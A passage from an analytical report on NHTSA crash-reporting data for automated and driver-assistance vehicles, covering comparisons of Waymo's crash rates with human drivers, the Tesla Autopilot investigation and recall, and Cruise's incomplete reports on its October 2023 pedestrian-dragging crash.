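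Teoh and colleagues also had to drop about a quarter of the 977 incidents. Of those dropped, 107 happened while a person was driving, 88 were not on public roads, and 76 were not crashes, such as a car running over debris. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups.

Companies have also misreported ADS as Level 2 systems and Level 2 systems as ADS. Each mistake makes one technology look safer and the other more dangerous. NHTSA says it is working with companies to correct the errors but has not published how common they are. A separate file holds incidents in which the company did not report the type of system, so an analyst who uses only the two main files will miss some crashes. The agency's charts also leave out reports that list the type as unknown.

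Some entries mislead even when they follow the instructions. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for crashes with no driver in 2021–2024 gives 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often tow an automated car because it can't continue by itself, for instance after a light knock to a sensor. Counting tows as a sign of severity therefore makes ADS crashes look worse than they were.

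NHTSA has also introduced a few errors. According to the change log in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), stray characters cut off some narratives in the first release, and a system fault left a Zoox report out of a monthly file in 2023. Several companies appeared under more than one name until March 2023. NHTSA corrected these errors, but someone using an old download might not know about them.

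### Redactions and changes in the rules

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA still sees the full report, so its own count is unaffected, but withholding these fields limits what anyone else can learn about causes.

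Lambert found that Tesla accounted for about 85% of Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports. The public can still see facts such as the city, month, road type and speed before the crash. But outsiders who search the narratives for types of failure will mostly find other manufacturers' failures, because they can read almost none of Tesla's narratives.

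The narrower reporting criteria of 2025 make trends over time hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the earlier ADS crashes they studied were less serious than those a reasonable person would report to the police. A sharp fall in ADS reports after the change would therefore be weak evidence of a change in safety.

An increase under the narrower rules is more informative, but only about the number of crashes. Lambert found that Tesla's monthly total kept reaching new highs in 2026, even though the narrower rules should have reduced it. He also noted that Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with automation on than any other company's, so the increase may reflect more driving rather than a worse system.

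The 2023 amendment added separate fields for hardware and software versions to the report form, which previously had one field for the version of the whole system. Analysts checking whether crashes became more common after a software update may therefore have less precise version information for crashes reported on the old form, even where the company has not redacted it.

### Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

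The Order does not require companies to report mileage, which researchers need to turn crash counts into rates. Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver, so most comparisons of crash rates are about Waymo.

Comparing Waymo's reported crashes per mile with human crash rates is still misleading, because companies report contacts that most drivers would never mention to the police. By one estimate, people in the United States fail to report over half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues tried to make the counts comparable by asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each automated vehicle's crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. The three researchers read the narratives, accepted an answer if two of them agreed, and settled the rest by discussion. They kept the crashes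 they thought a person would or might have reported.

| Stage of the IIHS study | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

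The researchers used 64 crashes in their final comparison, described in fewer than 4% of the original records. They divided these by about 50 million driverless miles to get a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. They calculated a human rate of 4.06 per million miles from police records in California, Arizona and Texas and federal estimates of mileage in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo was not running driverless cars at the time.

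Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

Deciding which crashes to keep is subjective, but the researchers may have kept too many of Waymo's. They found signs of police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they had judged definitely reportable, so the study may include some automated crashes of a kind that would never appear in the human data.

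The injury comparison needs more caution. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between ADS and human drivers in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo may also have driven on different kinds of streets. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit.

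Earlier journal studies reached broadly similar results by other methods. According to Jang's summary, Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared the crashes Waymo reported under the Order over 7.1 million miles with published human benchmarks. They found that Waymo had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. To account for underreporting, they added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total instead of removing minor crashes from Waymo's. This assumes that people's unreported crashes resemble the minor ones Waymo has to report.

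In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues separated crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance liability claims instead of police records. They compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, adjusted by zip code, and also found substantial reductions.

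These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in the places where they operated. But the studies are less independent than they look, because they all rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. They also can't support claims about other companies or Level 2 systems.

Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, which require mileage. Jang used 828 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported human crashes, and varied the definition of a reportable crash to see which differences persisted. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes, between 19% and 56% of the human share. So did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, at 23% to 46%. But the turning result depends partly on how the model interpreted the narratives, and neither result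 shows how often the cars crash.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. This comparison might overstate the driverless cars' advantage, because a car that brakes abruptly gets hit from behind more often. Jang looked for signs of this and found none. Human-driven cars in rear-end crashes were at least as likely as driverless cars to have been standing still.

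Results also depend heavily on a study's design. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones under similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but they crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times as often when turning. The turning result seems to contradict Jang's, but Abdel-Aty and Ding counted all turns and mixed ADS with Level 2 systems. Including Level 2 systems also means that some crashes are missing from the data because manufacturers never hear about them.

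There is no comparable public benchmark for Level 2 systems, but manufacturers' mileage data could help build one. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, pooled this data from several competing manufacturers to study how well driver assistance features work. Some cars sent their mileage over a mobile connection, and dealers recorded it for others during visits. The study shows that such pooling is possible, but a Level 2 benchmark would need the number of miles driven with the system on.

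Until then, the public has to rely on figures that companies choose to publish. In a letter to NHTSA that draws on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized Tesla's claims for its Full Self-Driving system (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to the letter, Tesla compared air bag crashes in its own fleet with national figures for crashes that ended in a tow, which include many milder ones. It also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older, and left out crashes if the system had been off for more than five seconds. The first two choices would make Tesla's system look safer even if it had no effect on crashes.

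### The dispute over mileage, verification and redaction

Carmakers were among the first to complain that the Order did not collect mileage. In *Context Matters for Crash Reporting Requirements*, Bozzella (2021), head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote that the public could not judge the safety of ADS without knowing how many vehicles were in use and how far they had driven. He pointed out that California already collected mileage for ADS.

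The Alliance, which also calls itself Auto Innovators, still says the data lack context, but Auto Innovators (2026) did not ask for mileage reporting. The group asked to end Level 2 reporting and shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in European rules. It argued that NHTSA would still have owner complaints and early warning reports, although the agency had learned little about automation from those sources before 2021.

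The Alliance has a better argument about cost. Companies have to check every crash they hear about, not only those they end up reporting. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules. NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year under the Order. The number of crashes to check will grow as more cars have Level 2 systems.

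In its comment on the renewal, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to keep one up-to-date record for each crash. It also asked for reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports, which would make comparisons with human drivers easier. That change could exclude minor crashes that help reveal a failure class, but IIHS suggested a shorter form for reporting them. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

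The senators also wanted NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet sizes and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind companies' public safety claims. In their view, without this information the agency cannot tell whether those claims are true.

NHTSA had already rejected most of these ideas in May 2026, partly because the Order is meant to give early warning and is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) supports part of this position by arguing that watching for incidents and comparing systems are different goals that need different data.

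Even for early warning, mileage data would help distinguish a worsening fault from a growing fleet. ADS operators should be able to report it with little effort, since they run their own fleets and Waymo already publishes its figures. For Level 2 systems, mileage alone would help less, because dividing an incomplete crash count by an accurate mileage still gives a misleading rate.

The more urgent need for Level 2 systems is to make sure that companies learn about crashes. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars be required to identify and report incidents. This could apply to cars already on the road, but a company might avoid the duty by building cars that send back less data. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the Order's criteria. That would close the loophole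 but take years to reach most of the fleet, so the two proposals would work better together.

NHTSA said that it already looks at police reports, news coverage and complaints to see whether companies are leaving crashes out. It objected that independent checks would cause delay, but this applies only to checks made before a company files. Auditing a sample of crashes afterwards would not delay reporting, and if the auditors found those crashes independently, NHTSA could use the overlap with company reports to estimate how many crashes were missing.

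The argument over redaction is mainly about narratives. Consumer Reports wants a strong presumption that the details of a crash on a public road will be public, and IIHS wants NHTSA to bar companies from redacting whole narratives. The senators asked why the agency lets Tesla do so. In response to earlier comments, NHTSA said that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had withheld. A redaction in the files shows that a company has claimed confidentiality, but the agency may not have agreed.

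Tesla may have more to protect than its competitors, since a narrative based on detailed vehicle data could reveal how its software works. That would justify removing particular technical details, but it is a weak reason to redact the whole account of a crash. According to Lambert, GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

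## Tesla Autopilot: 956 crashes sorted into failure classes

ODI can read the narratives that Tesla withholds from the public and can ask the company for video and vehicle logs. It used this material to investigate Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024, which led to a recall of about two million cars. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

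The case began with eleven crashes since January 2018, which ODI listed in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). In each, a Tesla with Autopilot or its cruise control on hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The eleven crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

The Order had little to do with this first step, because ten of the eleven crashes happened before NHTSA issued it and the other happened eleven days afterwards. Owner complaints didn't contribute either, since ODI recorded none. In the oldest case, which was already well known, a Model S hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, and the NTSB had found that the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to the law firm Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes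 Involving Autopilot*.

### From emergency vehicles to inattentive drivers

Eleven crashes into emergency vehicles suggest a fault in detection, such as flashing lights disrupting the software at night. Tesla seems to have worked on that problem first. According to Fortune (2022), it sent cars an update in the fall of 2021 to improve detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall.

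Meanwhile, ODI looked for more crashes of the same kind. It dropped one of the original eleven, because the car had hit a police vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. Some of the six involved trucks that carry a crash cushion to protect road crews. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), ODI learned through the Order about one of the six, a 2020 crash into a police vehicle in Texas that Tesla reported in March 2022. Two more came from Tesla's answer to an information request NHTSA sent before the Order existed. The other three happened after the investigation opened, and ODI did not specify how it learned of them.

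In most of these sixteen crashes, the forward collision warning went off before impact, and in about half, the automatic emergency brakes came on. The cars had therefore often detected something, though too late, so the data did not fit a pure detection fault. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

The drivers had more time, since in the crashes with video the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which ODI had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet all eleven cars had registered hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the cars had given no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

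These drivers were apparently doing what the car required of them and still not watching the road. If that explains their crashes, it should also have led to crashes into things other than emergency vehicles. ODI reviewed 191 crashes of various kinds and removed 85 that had an outside cause or insufficient evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was use of the system in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads other than limited-access highways.

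ODI chose the 191 crashes partly because they had good data and partly because they looked typical of wider patterns in the reports. They were reasonable to study for mechanisms, but "about half" is not an estimate of how often inattention contributed to Autopilot crashes generally.

In June 2022 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which would examine how Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision. The 2021 opening statement had already included a plan to study how the cars monitored drivers, so the upgrade only changed the investigation's emphasis. NHTSA also repeated its position that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable.

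Two later crashes fitted the broader explanation, and better detection of emergency lights would not have helped in either. In March 2023, a Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, causing serious injuries. That July, another Model Y, traveling at highway speed in Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in time to avoid the first crash or reduce its severity, and in time to avoid the second.

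### How ODI coded the crashes

By the end of August 2023, ODI had collected reports of 956 crashes in which someone had at least initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It analyzed them in two batches.

The detailed sample contained 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For these, investigators studied data logs, video from the cars' cameras, and event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and steering around an impact. The supplemental sample contained 510 crashes that ODI gathered through the Order over the following year. For these, ODI relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, because Tesla supplied video and logs for only some of the crashes. Where ODI had neither, it assigned a confidence level to its own judgment based on the evidence Tesla said in the narrative that it held, such as full, partial or no video.

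| ODI's category | Detailed sample | Supplemental sample | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 (32%) | 68 (13%) | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 (12%) | 92 (18%) | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently overrode Autosteer | 55 (12%) | 56 (11%) | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 (3%) | 60 (12%) | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: indeterminate | 66 (15%) | 65 (13%) | 131 | 4 |
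| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 83 (19%) | 82 (16%) | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 (7%) | 50 (10%) | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 (7%) | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

ODI based its finding on the top three rows, which contain 467 crashes. It set aside the other 489, including more than half of the fatal crashes. The 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta involved a separate, more ambitious Tesla system that later investigations covered.

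In a frontal crash, the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object ahead of it. In a loss-of-traction crash, the car began to slide while Autosteer was on, often on a wet road. It usually left its lane almost at once and hit a barrier or something else. In an override crash, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without realizing it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering it properly. Of the 55 override crashes in the detailed sample, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

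The categories mix damage location ("frontal"), cause ("override"), blame ("other vehicle at fault") and product ("Full Self-Driving Beta"). A frontal crash with Full Self-Driving Beta on went into the product's row, and a crash that another driver started went into the excluded group even if an attentive Tesla driver could have avoided it. The scheme was good enough to show the patterns, but counting mechanisms would require recording impact, cause, blame and software version separately.

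NHTSA also published no figures on how reliable the coding was. Unlike the IIHS researchers who judged crashes from narratives, it did not report how many people coded each crash. It did not report how often coders agreed or how many of the 510 judgments had a low confidence level. Those figures would have been especially useful for the supplemental sample, where the main evidence was an account written by the company under investigation.

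NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the statement that closed the case, lists the sources of the 467 crashes. ODI attributed 421 to the Order or the media, 259 to Tesla, 12 to owner complaints and 10 to the death and injury claims in early warning reports. Many crashes came from more than one source. ODI counted the Order and the media together, but the table of categories shows that the three main categories include 216 supplemental crashes, all of which came through the Order. The Order therefore supplied between 216 (46%) and 421 (90%) of the 467 crashes.

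The count from the Order and the media was less complete for the worst crashes. It included only 9 of the 13 fatal ones, while the count from Tesla included 11. Some of the missing crashes probably happened before the Order took effect, but ODI would have had a weaker case if it had used Order reports alone.

### How strong is the evidence of inattention?

For frontal crashes, ODI tried to measure how long the driver could have seen the hazard. The detailed sample had enough data to do this for 109 of its 143 frontal crashes.

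| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, or 54% of those with data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 510 feet in that time, which is normally enough for an alert driver to brake or change lanes. If the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34 unmeasured crashes, the share would still be 41%.

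The closing statement said that an attentive driver had adequate time to avoid or mitigate the collision in all 211 frontal crashes, which is somewhat more than these data show. ODI published visibility times for only about half of the crashes, and in eight of those the driver had less than two seconds. NHTSA argued that quick action could have made even those eight crashes less severe. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that the driver could have avoided the crash.

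ODI also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% they did not brake, or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% they did not steer, or steered equally late. These percentages are high partly because drivers who looked up and braked in time did not crash, so ODI had no reports about them. People who rear-end a truck in an ordinary car often brake late too. The figures show that many of these drivers weren't paying attention, but not that Autopilot made them less attentive.

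To show that, ODI would ideally have compared similar drivers on similar roads with Autopilot on and off, but it relied on the design of the system instead. The most persuasive evidence is that drivers crashed while satisfying Tesla's own attention checks, which means the system meant to keep them attentive had failed to do so, whatever had distracted them.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems, drawing on information requests it had sent to twelve of them in 2021 and its own tests of competing cars. Crash counts were not comparable between manufacturers, so the agency looked at how much of the driving each system would do, where drivers could use it, how easily they could turn it on and how firmly it kept them involved. Autopilot was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on use.

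One of the clearest differences between Autopilot and the other systems ODI tested was how they responded when a driver tried to adjust the car's path. Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while the others paused lane centering until the driver finished steering. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it thought the name might make people trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally used more modest words, such as "assist" or "team."

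This comparison connects the design quite directly to the override crashes, because a system that resumed steering by itself would have prevented at least some of them. The design's connection to frontal crashes is less direct. NHTSA published no scores for the other systems and no measure of how attentive their drivers were, so the public cannot check how much of an outlier Tesla was.

### Why the share of frontal crashes fell

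NHTSA wrote that the supplemental analysis "drew similar conclusions" to the detailed one. Both found the same three kinds of crash, but in very different proportions. Frontal crashes made up 32% of the detailed sample and 13% of the supplemental sample, a gap of 19 percentage points, while loss-of-traction crashes made up 12% and 18%. If the two samples had come from the same mix of crashes, a gap of more than about 5 points would occur by chance only one time in twenty.

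The frontal share fell because ODI was receiving many more reports of other kinds of crashes. Frontal crashes themselves rose from 2.6 a month in the detailed sample (143 over about 56 months) to 5.7 a month in the supplemental sample (68 over about a year). Loss-of-traction crashes rose faster, from about one a month to nearly eight.

The crashes that started the case explain little of the difference. Removing all sixteen emergency and road-crew crashes from the detailed sample lowers the frontal share only from 32% to 30%. The growth of Full Self-Driving Beta also explains little, since the frontal shares are 33% and 15% without the crashes in that row.

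Weaker evidence could have hidden some frontal crashes in the supplemental sample, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole difference from the detailed sample. A short narrative may not establish what the car hit or why, yet ODI called slightly fewer crashes indeterminate in the supplemental sample than in the detailed one. To match the detailed sample's frontal share, nearly all of the supplemental sample's 65 indeterminate crashes and 37 "other" crashes would have to have been frontal. Counting every one of them as frontal raises the share only to 33%, about the same as in the detailed sample.

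The best explanation is probably how crashes reached ODI. For most of the period the detailed sample covers, nobody had to report Autopilot crashes, so ODI was most likely to hear about those that led to news coverage, a lawsuit or a special investigation. Frontal crashes were far more likely to lead to one of these. In the detailed sample, the 143 frontal crashes caused 10 deaths and 49 injuries, while the 108 loss-of-traction and override crashes caused no deaths and 4 injuries. Before the Order, ODI could easily have missed a Tesla that slid into a barrier without hurting anyone. The Order then required Tesla to report any such crash it knew of if an air bag deployed or the car was towed away.

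ODI's preference for crashes with good data and familiar patterns may have added to the effect, if the 191 crashes it reviewed closely in 2022 made up a large part of the detailed sample. The crashes themselves may also have changed, since Tesla repeatedly updated its software and its drivers may have begun to use Autopilot more in bad weather. Splitting the detailed sample at June 2021, when the Order took effect, could help separate these explanations. A sudden drop in the frontal share at that point would suggest a change in reporting, while a gradual decline would suggest a change on the road. NHTSA has not published that split.

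Under the 1975 General Motors decision, NHTSA can find a defect from a significant number of failures without an accurate breakdown of them, and frontal crashes alone had killed 14 people. The breakdown matters more for deciding what to fix first. Someone who read only the detailed sample would probably have treated loss of traction as a minor problem, yet it was the largest of the three main categories in the supplemental sample. The end of tow-away reports for Level 2 systems will make some crashes of this type harder to find.

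### One failure class or three?

ODI attributed all three groups of crashes to a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority." In ODI's view, Autopilot did so much of the driving that drivers trusted it, but it did too little to keep them involved or to stop them from using it in unsuitable conditions.

That explanation may be correct, but the groups make more sense as at least three failure classes that share a weakness in design, because no single fix would prevent all three kinds of crash. Better attention checks could prevent many frontal crashes, but they would do less for a driver who is watching the road and doesn't know that Autosteer has switched off. That driver needs a clearer signal or a system that resumes by itself. A car that hydroplanes may leave its lane before even an attentive driver can react, so the system should slow down or refuse to steer on very wet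 roads. Tesla also made separate changes for attention and for overrides, and it dealt with hydroplaning in an update that was not part of the recall.

### Tesla's position and the recall

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, including every model it had built with any version of Autosteer up to December 7. The company wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis."

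Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. But it said that the driver operates the car and is responsible for it at all times, and that the danger arises when a driver misuses the feature. It entered "not reported" for the cause of the defect and identified only nine warranty claims that might be related to it. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it described its analysis as consistent with Tesla's conclusion. Both agreed that the controls might be inadequate, but Tesla had not accepted ODI's account of the crashes.

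Tesla argued publicly that its customers were far safer with the choice to use Autopilot. It recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, compared with one for every 1.4 million miles without it, according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3.5, but they are not comparable because Tesla intended basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where drivers of any car crash less often per mile than on city streets. NHTSA noted that Tesla's published rates also typically count only crashes in which an air bag or similar device deployed.

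Even a fair comparison that favored Tesla would not have settled the dispute. The recall concerned crashes that a better attention system would have prevented, and Autopilot could allow some of those while still reducing crashes overall.

The remedy was a free software update sent over mobile or Wi-Fi connections, with five main changes:

- Drivers could choose a setting that turned on Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk. With this setting, overriding the steering also switched off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
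- The car applied stricter attention checks when it approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts became larger and moved higher on the screen.

### Did the remedy work?

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the investigation, ODI opened a recall query on whether the update had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. ODI had learned of these crashes mainly through the Order. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of traction and five involved an override. ODI recorded no injuries.

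The update did not eliminate any of the three kinds of crash, but we can't tell from these crashes how well it worked. There were 20 in about four and a half months, a much lower rate than the supplemental sample's average of 18 a month in the same three categories. The two rates can't be safely compared, because cars received the update at different times and ODI described its count as preliminary.

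ODI raised more specific concerns in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The agency's test center covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also adjusted the extra monitoring at the start of Autopilot use after releasing it, since a manufacturer can keep changing a software remedy after a recall.

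Two other updates dealt with hydroplaning and with high-speed crashes in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and now asked why the company had not included the fixes in it. An update outside a recall may work just as well, but the manufacturer does not have to formally notify owners or report how many cars have received it.

In the letter, ODI also asked for information that the Order does not collect. Tesla had to provide weekly mileage with and without Autopilot, separated by whether the car had the update, so that ODI could calculate crash rates before and after the remedy instead of comparing raw counts. ODI also asked how Tesla found out about crashes and whether its methods had changed, since better detection could make a successful remedy look like a failure.

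Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the letter showed that the recall had done little. He believed Tesla had done the least it thought it could get away with, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. ODI's test results support part of this criticism, but he made it before Tesla's July 1, 2024 deadline to answer the letter.

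The remedy had reached 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so distribution was not the problem. Few recalls that require a dealer visit could match that rate. But a car presumably counts as remedied once it has the software, whether or not its owner has turned on the single-pull setting.

The recall query was still open in April 2026, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a listing based on agency data. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision by early December, more than two and a half years after opening the query.

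## Cruise and Tesla: incomplete and late reports

For many of the later Autopilot crashes, ODI had little evidence besides Tesla's own account. Such evidence is useful only if companies report what they know and do so on time. In October 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, left the most important fact out of two reports on the same crash. In August 2025 ODI opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes.

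### The San Francisco crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped briefly, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

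The speeds come from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis along with a review of Cruise's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

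After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping at once and pulling over to clear the road, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the car's lidar, which locates objects with laser light. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, classed the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map ruled that position out. The car stopped after 20 feet only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which triggered a malfunction response. Otherwise it might have driven on for 100 feet or more in search of a place to stop.

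### What Cruise knew and what it reported

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director told colleagues on an internal message channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met with NHTSA later that morning. According to notes of a preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly."

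Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the crash and answer questions about it, but not to raise the dragging themselves. Connection problems kept NHTSA from seeing that part of the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it, even though NHTSA had asked beforehand how the car behaved after the impact.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 p.m. it filed its one-day report, which did not mention the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. The same deputy general counsel was among those who had to approve it, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

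The follow-up report due after ten days also omitted the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the crash and on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal repeated the original narrative, which no one reviewed. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that followed, dates the follow-up report to October 11. Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the Standing General Order on November 3, after General Motors had urged it to. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued that this was unnecessary because the company was about to disclose the dragging in a recall notice.

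The one-day deadline doesn't explain much of the omission, since Cruise knew the fact before it filed any report and still left it out more than a week later.

An NHTSA official told Cruise on October 13 that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials had noticed it on the afternoon of October 3, when the video played properly, and had asked whether the car moved with the woman underneath. Forbes published a local politician's account of the dragging on October 6. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it found out from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in the state.

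### Why the omission mattered

Cruise's report left out the dragging, so it described only a hit-and-run driver and a driverless car that could not stop in time. ODI had set aside 165 of the alleged Autopilot crashes because another vehicle was at fault, and an analyst could reasonably have done the same with this one. The fault Cruise could fix was the car's decision to pull over, which the report did not mention.

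Cruise identified this decision as the defect in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on November 2. The recall covered all 950 units of its driverless system. Cruise had written a software update that would have kept the car stationary in the San Francisco crash.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was about 0.05 to 0.5, and ODI could have waited years for a second one. In the Autopilot investigation, ODI could use hundreds of similar crashes to make up for thin narratives, but only one crash was known to involve the Cruise defect, so finding the defect depended on a full description of that crash.

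The omission probably did not delay the federal investigation by much, because NHTSA received the video on the same day as the first report. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on October 16. But those two weeks mattered to anyone deciding whether the cars should stay on the road. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Senior executives decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise did not pause all its driverless operations until October 26. Cruise's later estimate suggests such crashes would indeed be rare, but regulators could not weigh that judgment without knowing what had happened.

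ODI's investigation went beyond the recall to whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. ODI opened it after two crash reports under the Order and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. In its closing statement, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the office counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians in Cruise's records, only five of which were collisions. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. ODI closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. It gave no conclusion on whether the cars had been cautious enough.

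### The civil and criminal settlements

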